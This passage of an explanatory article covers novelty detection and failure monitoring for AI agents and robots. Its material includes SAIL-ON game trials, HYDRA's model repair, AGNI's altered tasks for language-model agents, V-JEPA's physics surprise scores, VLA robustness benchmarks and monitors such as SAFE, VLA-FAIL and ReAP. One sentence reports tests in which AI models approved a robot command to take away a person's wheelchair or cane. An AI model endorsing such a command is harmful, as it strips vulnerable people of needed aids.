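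Computing power is one obstacle. On Curiosity, AEGIS has 16 megabytes of memory and a 133 MHz processor, and the 2020 study did not establish how the novelty methods would perform within those limits. Tyson's description therefore still fits the rovers, but his explanation does not, because engineers have written software that picks out unusual rocks more often than AEGIS does.

### What happens after the alarm

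A recording does not change when a detector raises an alarm, so a test on recorded road images can count the obstacles a detector misses but cannot show whether a car would have stopped in time or whether needless braking would have caused a collision behind it. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how obstacle detection affects a car's planning. They point out that avoiding an animal requires a different response from avoiding lost cargo. Many detectors give both the same kind of score. Hodge and colleagues describe a plan that covers the immediate fallback, how to assess the effects of an alert, and how to correct the underlying problem.

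A robot's response also changes what it sees next. Tilting a mug may reveal a hearing aid and turn a weak first alarm into a clear one, while backing away from an obstacle may give the camera an angle missing from the training data and set off a second alarm. Even in the lander game, where some faults affected the flight as it happened, the policy never received the alarms and so could not respond to them. The Mars researchers could compare the isolation forest's choices with one expert's list, but Curiosity had driven on long before, so they could not send it back to fire its laser at the rocks the software selected.

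## Simulated and filmed worlds that break their own rules

A simulated world responds to what a program does, so researchers can study what happens after an alarm as well as before it. They can also secretly change the world's rules. In many earlier experiments, the people who designed a program also chose the surprises used to test it, so those surprises were not really unforeseen.

### Keeping the designers in the dark

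DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON from 2019 to 2023 to study novelty without this flaw. When announcing it, DARPA (2019) called for programs that could adapt to a new situation and then update their model of the world. Ten teams designed agents, programs that choose actions in an environment, and six other teams tested them. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the two groups were kept apart, so the designers did not know which novelties their agents would meet.

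Most of the tests were games. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, it fires birds from a slingshot at pigs protected by blocks. Other agents played Monopoly or a first-person shooter. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023) describes a test platform based on Minecraft, where one task is to make a pogo stick from materials such as wood and rubber. This takes about 60 actions, according to *NovelCraft* (2022), and the agent's plan fails if some of the trees stop producing rubber.

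The programme sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent plays a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops start in each other's places |
| Interactions | A piece that captures another is also removed |
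| Environment | Every three turns, all the pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a while |

By the end, every agent had to cope with all eight types in three different domains and a military one.

A small change can have large effects. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) give the example of recolouring Boardwalk, the most expensive property on the American Monopoly board, from blue to lime green. Players can build on a property only when they own every property of its colour, so whoever buys Boardwalk, now the only lime green property, can start building at once. But if Park Place, the other blue property, also turns lime green, the game is the same as before.

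This is why a definition of novelty has to separate how different something is from how much it matters. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, proposed definitions meant to work for games, pictures and robots alike. The state of the world, *w*, is novel if its dissimilarity from past experience, E, is above a threshold:

D_world(*w*, E) > δ_world

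A second dissimilarity function and threshold determine whether what the agent observes is novel. A separate quantity, regret, measures how much worse the agent performs its task. If a camera is too low to see a hearing aid in a mug, the world is novel but the observation is not. A turquoise mug is novel in both senses but causes no regret. The framework makes these distinctions precise, but engineers still have to choose the dissimilarity functions, and the results of the tests on photographs depended heavily on that choice.

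### Scoring detection and recovery separately

In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent plays a series of games. At some point the testers change a rule without telling the agent, and the change lasts for the rest of the trial. The agent has to react while it plays and cannot stop to retrain. The testers count the change as correctly detected only if the agent raises an alarm after it and none before. They also record how many games pass before the alarm.

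They measure recovery by comparing the agent with a baseline, a good player with no means of handling novelty. One measure divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another is the agent's share of their combined performance after the change:

agent after / (agent after + baseline after)

Suppose the baseline wins 60 per cent of its games before the change and 30 per cent afterwards, while the agent wins 48 per cent afterwards. The first measure is 48/60, or 0.8, so the agent wins nearly as often as the baseline did before the change. The second is 48/(48 + 30), or about 0.62, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline.

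### From a missed shot to a new value for gravity

The HYDRA agent carries out the whole sequence from prediction to repair. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe the versions they built for Science Birds, the pogo-stick task and a more complicated CartPole. Like Shakey's planner, HYDRA uses a hand-written model, but its model also covers things that happen without the agent acting, such as a bird's flight under gravity. Each process is a separate part of the model, so the agent can change one without changing the rest.

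Suppose HYDRA fires a bird at 20 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. With gravity at the usual 9.8 metres per second squared, its model predicts that the bird will land 41 metres away after 2.9 seconds. Instead the bird lands 50 metres away after 3.5 seconds. HYDRA compares the prediction with the observation. The difference is larger than ordinary errors can explain, so HYDRA starts looking for a repair to the model.

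HYDRA searches for a change to the model that fits what it observed. Raising the launch speed to 22.1 metres per second would give the right distance, but the flight would last only 3.2 seconds. Lowering gravity to 8.0 metres per second squared gives both the right distance and the right time. HYDRA plans its next shot with the new value, firing at about 18 metres per second to hit something 41 metres away. A person can read the repair to see what the agent has concluded.

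The search can only change what is in the model. If a tailwind had carried the bird and the model had no term for wind, HYDRA would still have detected the error, but it could only have adjusted gravity or another existing quantity to a wrong value. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the possible changes are infinite, and they advise designers to model as many relevant aspects of the environment as is practical. They report that HYDRA adapts quickly to certain types of novelty.

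### Winning without noticing

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) reported the results of one independent SAIL-ON evaluation, in which their agent played Monopoly against three simpler programs, in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. The agent keeps expected values for rents, prices and dice, and uses them to estimate how good each possible position is. It can read some changes, such as a new rent, directly from the state of the game, but it has to infer others from evidence. It detects a loaded die, for example, by updating its estimate of how often each number comes up. If it starts as though it had seen each face ten times, and 30 of the next 60 throws are sixes, its estimate for a six rises from one in six to one in three. It then recalculates where players are likely to land and how much rent they will pay.

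Each trial had 100 games. In the table, class novelties are new kinds of object or action, attribute novelties are changes such as different rents, and representation novelties are changes such as a rearranged board. All figures are percentages, and the best competitor may be a different team in each column.

| Novelty | Trials correctly detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
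| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 47 | 20 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 80 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32 | 13 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

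The agent correctly detected most of the attribute novelties, although its designers did not know in advance what they would be. But better detection often did not go with more wins. The agent detected only about a third of the hard representation novelties, yet it won those games more often than ordinary ones, probably because it calculated from the current state of the board whether or not it had detected a change. With the hard class novelties, it detected twice as many changes as any competitor but won fewer games than the best of them.

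Holder and colleagues also concluded from the programme as a whole that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents coped because their way of playing did not rely on what had changed. Agents that could identify the type of novelty as well as detect it were not much better at adapting to it.

That kind of resilience is enough for a turquoise mug but not for a hearing aid, which the robot destroys by carrying on.

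### Altered tasks for software agents

The newest experiments apply the same idea to language models that operate a computer by typing commands. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AGNI, a system that generates the changes automatically. It takes a task that an agent has completed and looks for an assumption behind the solution, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. It then breaks that assumption, for instance by making the folder read-only, without mentioning the change in the instructions. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old solution now fails and a different one works.

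On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, seven models completed an average of 84.1 per cent of the original tasks and 53.4 per cent of the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini completed more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 (94.5 per cent against 92.7) but fewer of the altered ones (61.9 per cent against 74.7).

Singh and colleagues also had a language model go through the recordings and mark how far each agent got in dealing with the change:

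| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the original task | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Completed the altered task | 74.5% | 35.5% |
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Worked out what it was | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 more often failed at the next steps. Weaker models tended to repeat commands that had already failed. When the researchers added a description of the change to the instructions, but no advice on how to respond, the seven models regained an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost performance.

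This seems to contradict SAIL-ON's finding that characterising a novelty helped little, but the two studies measured different things. SAIL-ON's agents had to describe the novelty in terms of the eight types. Knowing that a change concerns "relations" does not help an agent decide what to do, whereas knowing that a folder is read-only practically settles it. GPT-5.5 is also a stronger model in general, so its better diagnoses may not fully explain its better recovery.

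Training on altered tasks helps. Ordinary training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on original tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on altered ones. When the researchers replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions, the score on altered tasks rose to 27.6 per cent and the score on original tasks barely changed. None of the altered tasks in the test had appeared in training. However, AGNI used GPT-5.5 to invent all the changes and discarded any task that GPT-5.5 could not solve, so the results do not cover changes that no model could handle.

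### Measuring surprise at impossible films

Monopoly agents and HYDRA compare the world with expectations that people wrote down. A network can also learn what to expect by watching videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this with V-JEPA, a model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. During training, they hid parts of ordinary videos, and the network learned to predict the features of the missing parts. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree.

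To measure surprise, the researchers gave V-JEPA the first few frames of a film and had it predict the features of the next ones. They then compared the prediction with the features of what the film actually showed:

surprise = ‖predicted features − actual features‖₁

The bars with a small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the actual frames should differ from the prediction and the surprise should rise.

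The method comes from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The researchers used pairs of films that were the same except for one impossible event, and counted an answer as correct if V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible film. Guessing would score 50 per cent. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on a test called IntPhys, 66 per cent on a second and 62 per cent on a third. Networks with the same design but no training scored close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored over 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys. None of these networks had a built-in rule that objects continue to exist when hidden.

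V-JEPA did poorly on some other rules. It was no better than the untrained networks at detecting when one solid object passed through another or when a collision broke the laws of physics. It could process only three or four seconds of video at a time. It also could not take actions as input, so it could predict what an onlooker would see but not what would follow from a robot's own movement. World models for robot arms add this input.

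In June 2025, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta published a harder test, *IntPhys 2*. It contains 1,416 realistic films of about ten seconds each, many with a moving camera. The films come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it, then either changes direction or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is normal without the brick and impossible with it. A model therefore cannot tell whether a film is possible from the brick or the ball's movement alone.

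These are the scores, in per cent. Bordes and colleagues kept the answers to the last set of films secret.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, secret answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near chance on the harder films. These films hide objects for longer, possibly for longer than the model's short memory lasts. The table includes only models available by mid-2025, so later ones may do better.

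*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the surprise of several V-JEPA models frame by frame for two pairs of films, one that every model got right and one that every model got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible films were almost the same, so a little noise could have decided which had the higher average, even in the pair the models got right. A robot would also have to decide whether to stop from a single curve, with no matching film of normal events for comparison.

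### How often people notice

For IntPhys 2, three people rated each film from completely implausible to very plausible, after first watching ten normal films. The researchers used the majority view, which hides some individual mistakes. For the models, they reported the best result from several settings, but people still scored far higher. On the original IntPhys, however, V-JEPA equalled or beat people on every property. *NovPhy* (2023) compared agents with human players in games like Angry Birds and found that the agents had a lot of room for improvement. People also find some changes harder than others, and *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) used human players to check a measure of how hard a new object is to detect.

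The viewers of IntPhys 2 knew they were looking for something implausible. People do much worse when they are busy with something else, as Orzel pointed out in reply to Tyson. Orzel had in mind the experiment in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999). Each participant watched a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs, and had to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game and was visible for five seconds. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the participants had noticed anything unusual, and eventually whether they had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella.

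The experiment had 16 versions with 12 people in each, and 46 per cent of the 192 people whose results counted missed the visitor. Some versions used three recordings laid over each other, so that the players looked transparent. When the researchers filmed everyone together in the ordinary way, 33 per cent still missed the visitor. People missed it more often when they had to count bounced and thrown passes separately. In another version, the gorilla stopped in the middle, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and only half of the 12 viewers noticed.

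What viewers were looking for strongly affected what they noticed. The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of those watching the black team noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those watching the white team. In an older study that Simons and Chabris describe, viewers who did not have to count anything always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

Experts can make the same mistake in their own field. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues as perhaps the best known in radiology. Drew's team asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Researchers have also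 used medically important unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass.

People may still take in some of this information. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports newer work in which people showed signs of awareness of objects they had not knowingly seen. Similarly, the ImageNet networks held information that their novelty scores did not use well.

These experiments support Orzel's objection to Tyson, but they do not show how often someone loading a dishwasher would overlook a hearing aid. That person handles the mug and looks inside it for leftovers, which is closer to what Schmitt was doing on the Moon than to counting passes.

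### How much a broken rule says about a kitchen

SAIL-ON is direct evidence against the strict form of the sceptical claim. Programs detected changes that their designers had not been told about, and sometimes identified what had changed and adapted to it. But the designers knew that something would change, and they knew Monopoly, so they could guess that rents, dice and the layout of the board were worth tracking, even without knowing which of them the testers would alter.

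Games also have exact rules, so a single violation can prove that something is unusual. If a die lands on seven, for example, it is not a standard die. Kitchens have few rules like that. People leave mugs on the floor, put spoons in the freezer and dry socks on the oven door, and a robot that treated each of these as a violation would stop too often to finish its work. A hearing aid at the bottom of a mug breaks no law of physics, so even a robot with a perfect score on IntPhys 2 could fail to notice it.

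The games also give an agent more chances. If it has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a changed rule in each game, independently of the other games, the probability that it will have detected the change after ten games is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. An agent that loses the first few games while it learns can still do well in a trial of 100. In the hearing aid example, the robot has only one 30 per cent chance and does not get another after the wash.

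## Experiments on robot arms that meet new conditions

Experiments with robot arms give more direct evidence about kitchens than games or films do, because the arms must grasp objects in varying conditions. Researchers have tested how well learned policies work when conditions change, and whether a runtime monitor can raise an alarm before the robot fails. Most of the policy tests use simulation, but several monitors have also run on physical arms.

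### From demonstrations to movements

To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), engineers usually take a network already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts and add a component that outputs movements. People then steer a robot through each task many times, and these demonstrations become the training examples. According to *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026), LIBERO, one of the most widely used tests, has 130 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. After training, a model attempts the same tasks from a fixed set of starting positions.

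Several recent VLAs succeed in about 97 per cent of these rollouts (complete attempts at a task). But because the test closely resembles the training, a policy might score well by finding the most similar moment in the demonstrations and repeating what the person did.

### How far success falls

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time. These are the success rates of three of the ten policies they tested, in per cent:

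| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which helps explain why it copes better than OpenVLA. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of rollouts.

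Some of the robustness was misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks when the researchers deleted the instruction. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, policies tended to pick up the soup anyway. Adding objects to the scene did little harm to several policies' performance, but moving the target object did much more harm, which suggests that the policies had partly learned to reach for a particular place instead of identifying the object.

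Newer policies handle new conditions much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8 per cent across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, and 96.2 per cent from unfamiliar starting poses, where π0 scored 6.6. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports 85.7 per cent overall for π0.5, the successor to π0. Camera changes remain difficult for many policies. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58 per cent when the camera changed and 60 per cent when the robot did. A policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), with no extra training for the altered scenes, succeeded in 95 per cent of rollouts under new lighting but only 66 per cent with new camera positions.

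Policies that do well on LIBERO-Plus can still fail under other changes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs in 93,800 rollouts, using 22 kinds of change at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent under normal conditions to 40–63 per cent under altered ones. π0.5 did best in both cases, but its success rate still fell from 97 to 62.7 per cent.

Covering part of the camera image lowered the policies' success rates the most, to a third of normal on average. Delaying the movement commands lowered them to about half of normal, and placing an extra object on the table lowered them to 78 per cent of normal. Adding distracting text to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with almost no successes, even though it sometimes succeeds without any instruction.

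*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed the robot's hardware, for example by making its motors respond more strongly or adding errors to its position readings. Training policies on altered pictures did not protect them any better against faults that left the camera image unchanged.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites strong agreement between results from physical robots and those from simulations that closely copy a particular robot's surroundings. But LIBERO does not copy a particular kitchen, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often a robot would fail in one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a physical robot with its camera in a position absent from training. A policy trained on several camera views succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand. Training it to produce consistent movements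 across views raised this to 14. The improved policy succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which required less precision.

These policies often work under lighting and backgrounds that were not in their training data, so a turquoise mug would probably cause little trouble. But people can move a camera slightly without thinking about it, and that may be enough to make a robot miss the mug.

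### Novelty and failure

A robot that fails in a new situation could still avoid harm if a monitor raised an alarm in time. The monitor could look for unfamiliar situations or for attempts that are about to fail, and the two often differ:

| Situation | Novel? | Does the mug reach the rack? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary white mug | No | Yes |
| Turquoise mug | Yes | Yes |
| White mug slips out of the gripper | No | No |
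| Mug with a handle too thick to grip | Yes | No |
| White mug with a hearing aid inside | Yes | Yes |

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the images a simulated robot received. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 rollouts. With changed colours, the robot succeeded in all 100 rollouts, which is odd because it failed 43 times with normal colours. Even so, the result shows that a detector of unfamiliar colours could raise many needless alarms.

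An earlier study, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), presented a detector designed to respond only to changes that made the robot perform worse. A simulated arm grasped mugs in batches of ten while the researchers placed the mugs in progressively harder positions. The detector's score rose as performance fell, and mugs from the training distribution did not set it off. Because the detector scored whole batches, it could not have identified a single mug with an unexpected object in it.

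In most of the newer monitoring experiments, researchers also measure failure, and they define success as completing the instruction. Under that definition, a monitor should raise no alarm for either the turquoise mug or the hearing aid, and stopping the robot for the hearing aid would count as a false alarm. A monitor could therefore get a perfect score and still let the robot wash every hearing aid. Engineers could change the definition to "the mug is in the rack and nothing is damaged", but they would then need examples of damage or some other way to recognise it.

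An instruction can also be harmful in itself. Lindahl (2025) describes tests in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, away from its user. A monitor that checks only whether the robot completes its instructions would count taking the aid away as a success.

### Comparing successive plans

Most recent VLAs plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and then make a new plan from the latest camera image. The unused end of the old plan overlaps the start of the new one. The Sentinel monitor, introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), checks whether the overlapping parts agree. If one plan moves the gripper to the left of a mug and the next moves it to the right, the policy may be failing.

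One disagreement is weak evidence of failure, because there may be two good ways to grasp a mug. Sentinel therefore samples many possible plans each time and compares their distributions. This part of the monitor, called STAC, catches erratic behaviour but can miss consistent mistakes, such as a robot repeatedly closing its gripper beside the mug. To catch these, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress from video. Neither part needs examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes tests in which simulated robots closed a box and covered an object, and a physical robot tucked in a chair.

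Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a cheaper comparison that needs only one plan at a time. For each direction of movement, it is

disagreement = average distance between the old and new plans / range of movement in the new plan

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 8 and 6 cm. The plans differ by 0, 3 and 6 cm, an average of 3 cm. The new plan covers a range of 4 cm, and dividing the average by this range gives a disagreement of 0.75. Because of this division, a 3 cm difference counts for more during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one.

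The monitor then smooths the result by adding a tenth of the new disagreement to nine tenths of the previous score. Starting from 0, a single disagreement of 0.75 raises the score to only 0.075. If the threshold were 0.4, the disagreement would have to stay at 0.75 for eight plans to trigger an alarm. Smoothing keeps the monitor from raising an alarm every time the robot changes course, but it also delays alarms for real failures.

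### Reading the policy's internal features

A policy can make smooth, consistent plans and still fail, so other monitors use the numbers inside the policy's network. *SAFE* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a monitor that passes the features just before the final layer to a small second network, which outputs a risk of failure at every step. Researchers train this second network on successful and failed rollouts of the policy. The aim is to detect failures even on tasks outside the monitor's training data, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help.

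SAFE is trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, with no record of when a failed rollout went wrong. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE treats even the good grasp as an example of failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead train a monitor to give the worst moment of a failed rollout a higher score than the worst moment of a successful one. A second training rule favours scores that are low before the failure appears to start and high afterwards. In their tests, which included a physical xArm 6 robot, the method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 points over the best monitor of SAFE's kind. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without a false alarm, so guessing scores 50%.

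Collecting examples of failure can be expensive or dangerous. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful rollouts and treats departures from them as signs of failure. Of the several novelty scores tested, learned ones worked best. One of these, logpZO, estimates how typical the policy's observations of the scene are.

VLA-FAIL also needs no examples of failures. Besides comparing plans, it measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from training. The network has a separate set of features for each movement in a plan, so the monitor compares each set with the training average for that movement and keeps the largest distance. The VLAs in these tests build each plan by gradually refining random noise. Different noise changes the features even if the camera image stays the same, so the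 monitor uses the same noise every time it calculates them. It raises an alarm if either the distance or the disagreement between plans exceeds its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs on six physical tasks, running roughly 80 rollouts for each policy. They reported average precision, based here on the share of alarms that were correct, and a delay score, which is lower when alarms are both early and correct. The best delay score is 0, and a missed failure counts as 1.

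| Task | X-VLA: precision | X-VLA: delay | π0.5: precision | π0.5: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Cups | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Stack T | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The two policies are hard to compare from these figures, because high precision is easier to achieve when a policy fails more often. If 80 per cent of rollouts fail, even random alarms are right 80 per cent of the time.

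The two detectors caught different problems. Comparing plans worked well when the robot made quick, jerky movements. Measuring distance was better when the robot kept repeating the same action or fell back on movements that did not fit the scene. Seligmann and colleagues concluded that only the combination was reliable across tasks. But with π0.5 on the physical tasks, comparing plans alone had an average precision of 0.83, against 0.77 for the combination, with the same average delay. The combination did help on some tasks, such as the drawer and the cups.

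VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, so it can run on a working robot. But it can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the policy's features nor its plans look unusual. A robot that smoothly loads a mug with a hearing aid inside would probably pass the plan check. The distance check might catch the hearing aid, but only if it changes the features enough.

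### Thresholds that vary over a rollout

A monitor's score can rise and fall during a successful rollout. It might be low while an arm reaches for a mug, high as the fingers make contact, and lower again as the arm lifts the mug. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid a false alarm at contact, so it may miss a problem during the lift.

FAIL-Detect, SAFE and several later monitors use a threshold that follows the usual pattern:

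threshold at step *t* = average score at step *t* + margin

To set the margin, engineers can work out the average from one group of successful rollouts and then take a second group of 99. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest amount by which its score exceeded the average. If they accept false alarms in 5 per cent of successful rollouts, they use the fifth-largest of these amounts as the margin. Each rollout contributes only one number, so ordinary conformal calibration applies even though successive moments in a rollout depend on one another.

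Suppose the margin is 0.15:

| Stage | Average score | Threshold | Score in a new rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Touching the mug | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Lifting | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The monitor raises an alarm during the lift. A constant threshold of 0.65 would have missed the problem, and one of 0.40 would have caused a false alarm when the robot touched the mug.

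The guarantee covers the whole rollout, which matters because a rollout contains hundreds of chances for a false alarm. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal features, and it ranked the moments shortly before a failure above other moments with an AUROC of 0.972. When they set its threshold so that 5 per cent of individual steps in normal rollouts scored above it, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 normal rollouts failed, but a robot that interrupts its work about three times per rollout would be of little use.

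Thresholds that vary with the time step work badly if some rollouts take much longer than others. A robot that needs two attempts to open a drawer may still be pulling the handle at a step when it would normally be lifting something out. Seligmann and colleagues used constant thresholds for this reason. *RAFAIL* (2026) instead gives its novelty detectors information about how far the task has progressed. It has a separate detector for each relationship between objects, so an alarm can also indicate which relationship looks wrong.

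### Predicting the result of an action

The monitors above mostly check what the robot can already see or what it plans to do. A gripper approaching a mug may look normal even if its next movement will knock the mug over. World models predict what a robot will observe next, so they can be used to check a movement before the robot makes it.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built such a monitor in two stages. They first trained a detector to estimate the risk of failure from the current camera image. In the training data, they labelled every image from a successful rollout 0 and increased the label steadily from 0 to 1 over each failed rollout, to avoid treating the beginning of a failed rollout as a complete failure.

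ReAP also has a predictor, trained after the detector. It takes the movements that the policy proposes and the detector's features for the current image, and predicts what the features will be after those movements. The original detector then estimates the risk from the predicted features. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

The predictor uses the proposed movements. When the researchers trained it with all the movements set to zero, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.603. When they gave the normally trained predictor the movements from a different rollout of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.665. *ReAP* also describes two other recent, related monitors. Foresight detects failures from a world model's features, and ContactGuard predicts what will happen after the robot touches something.

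Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with earlier monitors on the same simulated tasks. They reported balanced accuracy *A*, a version *W* that gives more credit for earlier alarms, and the average alarm time *D*, as a fraction of the rollout, with missed failures counted as 1. The separate rates follow from these scores:

false alarm rate = 2 − 2*W* − *D*

detection rate = 2*A* − 1 + false alarm rate

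For ReAP with π0, *A* is 0.865, *W* is 0.780 and *D* is 0.395. The false alarm rate is therefore about 0.045 and the detection rate about 0.775. The table gives both rates for five monitors, calculated the same way and shown in per cent. "Alarm time" is how much of a failed rollout had passed, on average, when the monitor caught the failure. The π0 results are for ten LIBERO tasks, and the π0.5 results are for eight tasks from another simulated test, RoboTwin.

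| Monitor | π0: detection rate | π0: false alarm rate | π0: alarm time | π0.5: detection rate | π0.5: false alarm rate | π0.5: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, from Sentinel | 94 | 79 | 19 | 75 | 64 | 13 |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 84 | 12 | 35 | 70 | 15 | 37 |
| FIPER | 85 | 12 | 43 | 85 | 22 | 40 |
| SAFE | 84 | 11 | 26 | 55 | 22 | 29 |
| ReAP | 78 | 5 | 22 | 86 | 29 | 19 |

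FIPER combines the novelty of what the robot sees with uncertainty about what it should do. The SAFE figures are for the simpler of two versions. STAC caught most failures early, but it also raised alarms in most successful rollouts. The comparison leaves out Sentinel's vision-language model. That model might have caught some of the failures that STAC missed, but if either part could trigger an alarm, it could not have removed STAC's false alarms.

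ReAP had the best time-weighted score in all four simulated comparisons, but no monitor was best on every measure. With π0, SAFE caught more failures than ReAP but raised more than twice as many false alarms. With π0.5, FIPER caught almost as many failures as ReAP with fewer false alarms, though its alarms came later. A monitor may raise an early alarm because it has learned which tasks the policy usually fails, rather than because it has detected a specific problem.

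The false alarm rates are averages over five settings with targets from 5 to 25 per cent, so the average target was 15 per cent. ReAP's actual average with π0.5 was 29 per cent. ReAP combines two alarms, each with its own threshold, so its false alarm rate can approach twice the target if the two rarely make the same mistakes. A kitchen robot that handles 60 items a day would stop needlessly about 17 times a day at 29 per cent, compared with about three times at the 4.5 per cent that ReAP achieved with π0.

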